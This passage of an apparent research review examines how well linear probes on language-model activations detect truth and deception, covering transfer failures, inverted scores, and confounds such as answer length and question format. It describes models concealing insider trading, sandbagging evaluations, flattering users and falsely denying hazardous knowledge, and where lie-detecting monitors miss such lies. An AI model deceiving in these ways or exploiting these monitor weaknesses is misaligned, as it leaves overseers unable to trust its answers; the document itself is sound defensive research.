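The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep only one, and small differences in the data can determine which. Two sparse probes can therefore use different numbers to read the same information. The comparison of directions is also weak evidence. The study describes cosine similarities below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of only about 0.02, so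 a cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than unrelated directions produce. The poor transfer is better evidence of a difference between tasks than either comparison.

Transfer seems to depend on the difficulty of the statements as well as their subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained at layer 25 on simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated statements and conjunctions, even without any instruction to judge correctness. But the probes did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Similarly, a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

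The study's explanation for the counting result is that with two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting, so the training data may never have required the step that the test data depend on. A probe may have little to find in the hardest equations, since under one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on held-out examples of the same kind. The study didn't check whether the models could solve these equations, so a low score may mean that the model can't solve them rather than that it represents their truth separately.

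*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern. Probes trained on simple statements transferred well to logical transformations of those statements, but less well to question-answering datasets. Together, these results support a fairly general truth signal for facts a model can recall, and a much less general one for answers it has to work out.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

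Ying and colleagues set out to reconcile the successes and failures. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

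They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions with and without a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a certain answer. The model gave up its own answer to agree with the expert on 8.5% of questions. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they counted true statements as lies. They also used three existing tests of dishonesty, in which a model conceals insider trading, underperforms on purpose, or lies while playing a role.

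Training a probe on each dataset and testing it on all the others gives a matrix of transfer scores. Its main features for Llama-3.3-70B are as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one dataset | Held-out examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Truth types | Both kinds of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
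| Expectation-inverted lying | Truth types | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Held-out examples from each dataset | About as high as the best single-dataset probe |

Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another, and to some of the three dishonesty tests but not others. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method that gave the best average transfer among the five types, so the scores for transfer among those types are somewhat optimistic. But this choice can't explain the sharp contrast with the two kinds of lie.

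The success across five types could have explanations other than a very broad notion of truth. Frodo is fictional, so a probe trained on facts about the world would not be expected to rank the sentence about what he carried highly if it tracked only how the world is. The probes may be tracking truth within whatever setting a statement assumes. They may also be tracking agreement with what people generally say, which fits all five types because textbooks, novels and ordinary moral judgements each have a widely accepted version. Marks and Tegmark could not exclude this "commonly believed" explanation, and adding fiction and ethics does not exclude it either.

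Because expectation-inverted lying reverses the labels, a probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the prompt would score close to 0 on it, and one that tracked honesty as Ying and colleagues define it in this setting would score close to 1. The truth probes scored near chance. Transfer in the other direction gave 0.28, a weak inversion. Telling a model to pretend to be dishonest therefore appears to change how its activations separate true from false, and not just which of the two counts as a lie.

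### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues then compared the probes' directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even pairs with almost perfect transfer. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but their variation is concentrated in the equivalent of fewer than 200. Two probes can have very different weights on dimensions where the activations barely vary, which lowers their cosine similarity without affecting how they rank examples.

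Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weight vectors w_A and w_B, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. If the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The probes give almost the same scores because their directions differ only in the second coordinate, which barely varies.

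Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. This weakens the argument that low cosines show separate representations of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that ordinary cosine explained only 35% of the variation in its transfer losses, as one would expect from a noisy measure.

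Ying and colleagues leave a theory of this tight relationship to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and those of the probe trained on the test domain. Because the probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must rank the domain well too.

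The weighted cosine between two probes is useful for diagnosing a transfer failure, but it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain. It also provides no evidence about what a direction represents, since two probes that track the same confound would have a weighted cosine near 1.

### Removing directions, and the effect of chat training

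Ying and colleagues tested whether datasets with poor transfer between them still share truth directions. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. This produced five orthogonal directions, each of which separated true from false fairly well across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

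They then removed directions that only some of the datasets shared, and trained new probes on each dataset separately. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but mostly near chance on others. In another experiment, they used the LEACE method to erase everything that a linear probe could use to classify one truth type. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still classified their own data almost perfectly. However, these other probes now transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased.

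Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from universal to domain-specific, which they call the truthfulness spectrum. A statistical model fitted to their transfer and erasure scores gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

The erasure results are good evidence that the labels can be decoded along many directions. It is less clear that all of these are truth directions, because Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by whether it encodes the label. A direction that tracked a dataset artefact could also predict the label in one dataset and nowhere else. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements and their false versions, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced spurious features. In their steering experiments, several domain-specific directions slightly improved a smaller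 model's factual answers, which suggests that at least some are more than artefacts.

They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their chat versions, which developers trained further to act as assistants. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights.

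Ying and colleagues propose that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change in transfer is consistent across the Llama models. The link to behaviour is more speculative, because chat training changes many things at once and nobody has yet shown that reversing this shift makes a model less sycophantic. A truth probe validated on a base model may work less well as a monitor after further training.

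### What a probe trained on every domain shows

The reconciling argument rests largely on the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets at once. It did well on every dataset, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues infer that domain-general truth directions exist and that probes trained on a single dataset fail to find them.

However, this probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success on new examples isn't transfer between domains. It shows that a single direction can fit all the datasets, which is possible even if the domains have nothing in common.

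Suppose going from false to true shifts the average activation by (2, 0, 0) in one domain, (0, 2, 0) in another and (0, 0, 2) in a third, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. A probe trained on any one domain has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other two. But the direction (1, 1, 1), which is only the sum of three unrelated probes, has an AUROC of 0.95 on all three. If someone reversed the labels in the third domain, (1, 1, −1) would do equally well, even though the label would no longer mean the same thing in every domain.

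The expectation-inverted set contains this kind of reversal in real data, so a probe that fits both that set and the five truth types cannot be tracking factual truth alone. It might track a broader kind of honesty that takes the prompt into account, or it might combine separate signals, as in the example. Good performance on all the datasets does not distinguish between these two explanations.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* gives some support to the second possibility. Training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as training seven separate probes and adding their weights.

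A better test is to train on many domains and leave one out. When the same study did this, performance on the omitted task dropped substantially every time. The study also used labels from the omitted task to find the best weighted combination of the six other probes, and this combination also did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. The study concludes that the different geometries of truth are irreconcilable.

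That conclusion is also too strong, because such a drop can occur even when a shared direction exists. In the earlier example, truth shifted one number shared by both datasets by 1 and a number specific to each dataset by 3. The shared number alone gave an AUROC of 0.92, but a probe trained on one dataset scored only 0.67 on the other. With more domains built the same way, averaging the directions from six raises the score on a new domain to 0.81, and averaging forty raises it to 0.90, because averaging shrinks the domain-specific parts and leaves the shared part unchanged. A probe trained on the new domain itself would still be almost perfect. If the domains shared nothing, the score on a new domain would stay at 0.5 however many were averaged.

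A more informative test is therefore whether performance on an unseen domain keeps rising as training domains are added. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that suggests it does. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 diverse datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. This is better evidence for a general direction than the all-domain probe is, though the new tasks may still have shared a confound with the training datasets.

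Probes still transfer poorly to sycophantic lying. Even in base models, where transfer was better, probes trained only on other kinds of truth scored below 0.75. Ying and colleagues conclude that reliable detection still requires training on sycophantic examples, and they warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception.

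## Transfer studies of deception and lie probes

Truth probes transferred poorly to some kinds of lying, so a monitor for dishonest models may need to be trained on examples of deception instead. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The paper's probe on Llama-3.3-70B separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in scenarios very unlike its training data. Results in later studies, some on the same model, range from near-perfect transfer to strong inversion, where the probe scores honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

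### Learning deception from simple facts

The training data pair each of a few hundred simple facts with two system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The experimenters insert the same statement as the model's reply in both cases and ignore its last five tokens (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The remaining text might end at "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the statement will be true. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations on the remaining tokens which prompt the model was given.

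The two replies contain the same words, so the probe can't rely on their vocabulary, topic or truth. Any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues interpret this difference as the model's intent to complete the fact deceptively. It could also be a trace of having just read an instruction about deception. Both explanations fit the training data equally well.

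The probe used layer 22 of 80 and averaged its scores over the reply's tokens. In the test scenarios, the model played a trader who concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation ("sandbagging"), or played a character with a reason to lie. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies.

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is much stronger convergent evidence than transfer between two lists of template sentences, because the training and test data differ in format, length and subject, and nobody tells the trader to be a deceptive person. But the 1% false-positive rate applies only to ordinary chat. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider their probes robust enough to be the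 only defence.

### Other kinds of lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test lie detectors more broadly. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, which four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters wrote themselves. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Four of the seven datasets work as follows:

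- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a question about biology or computer security because the context is harmful.
- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer.

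Probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added examples of outright fabrication to the training data and tested logistic regression probes on Mistral Small 24B. The table gives the probes' AUROCs at two depths in the model. The probes in the last column were trained on half of each test set, using activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

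| Test set | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The labels can therefore be decoded in every set, but the transferred probes mostly fail to decode them. The inversion in the last row also occurs on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, where the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

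A simpler possible explanation for Llama is that most of its lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports such denials in 125 of the 139 lies, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A classifier that looks only for a denial has an AUROC of 0.916, and one that ranks denials below all other replies scores 0.084. A probe that tends to give denials low scores will therefore look strongly inverted, however the model represents lying.

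Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe on the same kind of instruction pairs at layer 40 instead of 20. Its AUROC on this dataset was 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because random directions at that layer often score up to 0.926. Most of the lies share one wording and most of the honest replies don't, so a direction can rank the dataset well just by scoring that wording higher than others.

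Probes trained on lies that models wrote themselves have also transferred poorly to other kinds of lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on one Liars' Bench dataset, in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive. With full access to the layers studied and the most training data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples of that kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. Beyond about 560 training examples, performance on the kind of lie used in training kept improving, while transfer got slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra data may fit a probe more closely to features of one type of lie.

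Language models fine-tuned to detect lies have the same difficulty as classifiers on activations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of weights added to Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Larger models often did better with only a prompt, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when judging its own replies.

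In that study, detectors trained on models' claims that they couldn't draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lying did. Their labels are uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them, but label noise alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

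### Deception in the context and in the reply

Two test sets labelled "deceptive" can require different things of a probe. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B using instruction pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes differed in how they found the direction and how they combined the tokens. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a set called AI Liar, where the best scored 0.992, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying.

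In AI Liar, the user's question and the model's reply are identical in the honest and deceptive versions. Only the information in the system prompt differs, and it determines whether the reply is a lie. Bajwa and Poesio call this deception context-defined. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive versions of each scenario share a question and a system prompt that gives the character a reason to lie. Only the reply differs, so the deception is content-defined.

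A probe that detected only whether the system prompt gave the model something to hide could reach an AUROC of 1 on AI Liar, because that is what changes between the two versions. On Roleplaying, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give the honest and deceptive replies in a scenario the same score. A probe that detected only features of the reply's wording would be at chance on AI Liar but could do well on Roleplaying.

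The training pairs are also context-defined, which makes AI Liar the easier test. The result of 0.706 suggests that the best probe also picked up a little from the replies. AI Liar has only 27 scenarios, so its scores are less certain than those on Roleplaying, which has 371, but sampling error can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

Doing well on both sets would not show that a probe tracks deception either. A probe whose score adds a context signal to a reply signal could do well on both, since each set varies one signal and holds the other constant. But it would score an honest reply higher under pressure to deceive than without that pressure. Natarajan and colleagues found an error of this sort when they had a model play a Boeing spokesperson, with a system prompt that told it to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. When the model truthfully answered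 a question about the 737 MAX, the probe with the default prompts flagged the answer as deceptive.

The distinction between context and content may also explain an asymmetry that Luikham (2026) reports in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. In one dataset, Llama-3.1-70B followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In the other, every scenario gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged from the reply whether it had done so. The best AUROC was 0.918 for probes trained on the instructed examples and tested on the spontaneous ones, and 0.999 in the other direction.

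Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception generalize better because they learn subtler traces of deception, or because the noisier labels make them less likely to rely on features of one setting. Another possible reason is that a probe can succeed on the instructed examples by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous examples, incentives are present whether or not the model deceives, so a probe has to use the reply. Consistent with this, Luikham found that a probe on the last token before the spontaneous replies scored only 0.604, so the prompt alone revealed little about the label.

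In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history, with an AUROC of 1 for all six pairs of training and test topics. This doesn't show that the probes track deception, because every lie followed the same "fiction game" prompt and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the prompt template.

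### Model size and training data

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains why their probes did worse than those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model. A larger model might represent the relation between a reply and its context more clearly, so a probe trained only on context could also pick up dishonest content. But the studies also differ in the relative depth of the layer they used and in the details of their prompts.

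Transfer was even worse in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes were trained on one of three test sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging). Their average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same set, but the mean across the 30 transfers between sets was 0.468. That mean combines successes and inversions, which partly cancel out. Transfer from role-playing to sandbagging was inverted in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

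The 70-billion-parameter model wrote the test replies and these small models only processed them, so their activations may not contain whatever accompanies a decision to deceive. The datasets also differ in format, since the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers and the role-playing replies are free-form dialogue. Even with the 1-billion-parameter model, detection within the sandbagging set was almost perfect, which suggests a shortcut in the text.

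Size did help within a dataset. On role-playing, the AUROC for Llama models rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. But the inversion on sandbagging did not fade over the same range, with scores of 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157. Those probes used a layer about 27.5% of the way through each model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used layer 15 of the same 8-billion-parameter model and scored 0.606 on the same transfer. Other settings also differed, so the layer may not be the only cause, but the comparison shows that a change of set-up can turn a strong inversion into weak transfer with no change in model size.

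The strongest evidence that model size isn't the whole explanation is that probes also fail on large models. Goyal and colleagues' average of 0.67 comes from models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 to 0.999 in the original study but 0.12 on Liars' Bench.

Training data has a large effect in every model size range studied. Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of facts explained less than 5% on either model. The layer also mattered little, although on Gemma the researchers compared only three layers, none of them early.

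Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of the facts. That is plausible, but the same result also raises a doubt about validity. Some of their prompts described different kinds of deception, which should produce different probes, but others only rephrased the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. If rephrasing changes the scores much, the scores depend on the method as well as the trait, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske wanted discriminant evidence to expose.

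Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how model size and training data together affect probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but did far worse when the style of the text changed, and this problem seemed worse in larger models. After Kumar added examples in several styles to the training data, average AUROC on styles absent from training was 0.979 to 0.983, and detection was near-perfect at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. The apparent effect of size was therefore due to narrow training data.

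More variety does not always help. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best results, and Hopkins and colleagues found that combining lie types did not improve generalization. The data Kumar added varied style, a confound, without changing what the label meant. Adding new lie types changes both, so a classifier can learn a separate cue for each type.

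### Attempts to repair transfer

Instead of relying on a single deception probe, Natarajan and colleagues used prompt pairs to build probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. On Gemma 2 9B, the default probe averaged 0.689 over ten test sets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. On artificial data with known deception types, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8, so a probe's name is only a rough guide to what it detects.

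Yoo and Skapars tried to restrict a probe to directions that generalize. They found the first 100 principal components of the activations on the Roleplaying dataset, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They then added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on a target dataset, but they fitted the probe's weights on Roleplaying alone. With 14 or 15 components on average, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

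This procedure shows that a direction learned from Roleplaying can rank the new examples well. It provides little evidence of validity, because the search used labels from the target dataset. Yoo and Skapars tested the chosen components on held-out examples, which guards against overfitting to particular replies but not against a confound present throughout the dataset.

Yoo and Skapars's second method used no target data. A language model read the Roleplaying examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalize. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This method tests the interpretation better because the components were chosen for a reason other than their success on the target. But a description of extreme examples may miss what a component tracks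 in ordinary ones, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for useful directions outside the deception datasets by having Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character. Restricting probes to the three main directions of variation among these characters improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, though it sometimes worsened performance on the dataset the probe was trained on.

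Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to larger models and tested what the directions track. One direction, the "persona contrast", is the difference between the average deceptive character and the average honest one. They added ten characters, including some who know an answer and claim not to. They also built a "knowledge direction" by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question so that the wording of the reply could not produce the difference.

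On Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary probe trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. The table compares this with the new directions. The last column covers only replies from the harm-pressure knowledge report that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

| Direction | Average transfer AUROC | AUROC on identical denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
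| Ordinary probe | 0.732 | – |
| Original persona contrast | 0.832 | 0.715 |
| Extended persona contrast | 0.916 | 0.721 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.823 | 0.793 |
| Extended contrast plus knowledge | 0.922 | 0.787 |

Extending the persona contrast raised average transfer by 0.084 but the score on identical denials by only 0.006. Neither persona contrast did better on those denials than the best random directions, which scored up to 0.733. A contrast built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting denials.

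For the persona contrasts, good transfer is also weak evidence that a direction built from deceptive characters measures deception in particular. With the harm-pressure knowledge report left out, the best transfer, 0.936, came from a contrast between flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceptive characters. Flattery is often insincere, so some overlap makes sense, but the flattery direction ranked lies slightly better than one built from deceptive characters.

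There is stronger evidence that the knowledge direction is valid, because it separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It did not separate them on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. However, the lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction could be tracking a difference between the questions. A classifier that saw only the text could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

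Adding the knowledge direction to the persona contrast raised average transfer on Llama only from 0.916 to 0.922, so transfer results alone give little reason to include it. The combination also did poorly on eight outside datasets from a lie-detection competition, most of them from models trained to lie. It averaged 0.657, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784.

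## Confounds that question-answering datasets share

Many truth probes learn to predict whether a model's own answers to questions are correct, rather than whether statements written by researchers are true. Researchers call them correctness probes or hallucination detectors, a hallucination being a fluent but wrong answer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, such probes transferred well among collections of factual questions. But wrong answers in all these collections might be longer than right ones, cluster in the same topics or question formats, or concern less familiar people and places. A probe that tracked any of these differences would also transfer.

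### Length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and a version of Natural Questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. The study then compared several published detectors with scores based only on length. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

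| Score | Llama | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much the activations differ across ten answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

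On Mistral, average answer length did better than every detector in the study except semantic entropy. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may mostly be a compute-intensive way of measuring length. The spread of lengths is less clearly a confound, because a model that gives ten answers of very different lengths is probably giving different answers, which is a sign of uncertainty and not just a superficial feature.

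None of these detectors is a trained probe. The comparison shows that answer length predicts correctness in datasets that probe studies also use, but it doesn't show how much probes rely on length. A probe that reads the activations after the model has answered could rely on it.

Some of the connection between length and correctness comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is high enough. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, even when they were accurate. A detector that tracks length therefore looks better with ROUGE labels. For Mistral's answers to the Natural Questions set, without example answers in the prompt, the Eigenscore detector had an AUROC of 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with a language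 model's judgements. If several datasets use ROUGE labels, a length-based detector will transfer among them partly because they share the same labelling fault.

A simple way to check for this is to compare responses of similar length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a probe for whether a response is supported by a source document, on data where length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When the study divided the responses into ten groups by length and compared scores only within each group, the probe's AUROC fell just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. A probe that tracked only length would have fallen to near 0.5. Similarly, the detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the length range.

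Another check is to hold correctness fixed and see whether the score still varies with length, which provides the discriminant evidence Campbell and Fiske asked for. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score instead of a probe. For Llama's answers to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the correlation between score and length weakened from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA it weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18. A detector can therefore pass this check on one question-answering dataset and partly fail it on another.

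### Question format and topic

A probe that reads the activations before the model starts answering has access to the whole question, though it can't measure the answer's length. A question's wording often reveals how easy it is to answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this effect with a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the words but not the probed model's activations.

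Researchers gave each question to a sentence encoder, a small model (22.7 million parameters) that turns a text into a vector summarising its meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict from the vector whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's only information about Llama was which training questions Llama had got right. Even so, its AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a collection of factual questions in 31 categories, and about 0.67 to 0.70 on five other datasets.

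One reason is that Llama answers questions on some topics more accurately than others, so a classifier that recognises the topic can make a good guess about whether an answer is correct. The question's format also helps the classifier. In the Mintaka dataset, Llama answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of numerical ones. When Seo and colleagues removed questions with two possible answers from HotpotQA, the encoder's AUROC fell from about 0.7 to 0.55.

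Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. ParaRel lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, although he worked in both. A classifier can then learn to predict failure for all questions about people's fields of work.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from the probe's. Their probe is a three-layer neural network instead of a linear classifier. They apply the method to ParaRel and to Explain, a set of requests to explain a named subject, first with the same topics in training and testing and then with different ones. The differences below come from the unrounded scores.

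| Test questions | Probe | Encoder | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Explain, topics seen in training | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, separating the topics reduced the probe's AUROC by 0.18 but doubled the remainder. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes rely more on information about the model when the question offers fewer shortcuts. But on Explain, the remainder fell by more than half, which they take as a sign that probes generalise poorly to long answers.

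The subtraction is hard to interpret because AUROCs don't add up. Suppose the probe combines two independent signals as well as possible, one from the question and one specific to the model, and both have normally distributed noise. An AUROC can be written as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the signals then combine as

z_probe² = z_question² + z_model².

For ParaRel with familiar topics, the probe's AUROC of 0.888 corresponds to z = 1.21 and the encoder's 0.826 to z = 0.94. This gives z_model = √(1.21² − 0.94²) ≈ 0.77, or an AUROC of 0.78 for the model-specific signal alone. With new topics, the same calculation gives √(0.53² − 0.19²) ≈ 0.50, or an AUROC of 0.69. So the model-specific signal would have weakened when the topics changed, although subtracting the AUROCs makes it appear to double. Its contribution looked small with familiar topics mainly because the question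 alone already brought the AUROC close to its maximum.

The two signals probably aren't independent in practice either. If Llama lacks knowledge of history, both the topic and that lack of knowledge predict failure on history questions. The subtraction then attributes their overlap entirely to the question. But a small encoder may not detect that a name is obscure, and then the remainder includes information about the question that Seo and colleagues would count as self-awareness.

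The encoder's score is useful even without the subtraction. The encoder reaches an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel without access to Llama's activations, so the same score from a probe does not establish that the probe reads anything specific to Llama.

Seo and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, which uses the probabilities of Llama's most likely first tokens when the model must answer in one word. On ParaRel with familiar topics, its AUROC was 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888. With new topics, it scored 0.731, slightly above the probe's 0.703. Anyone who chose the detector that did better on familiar topics would have picked the one that generalised less well.

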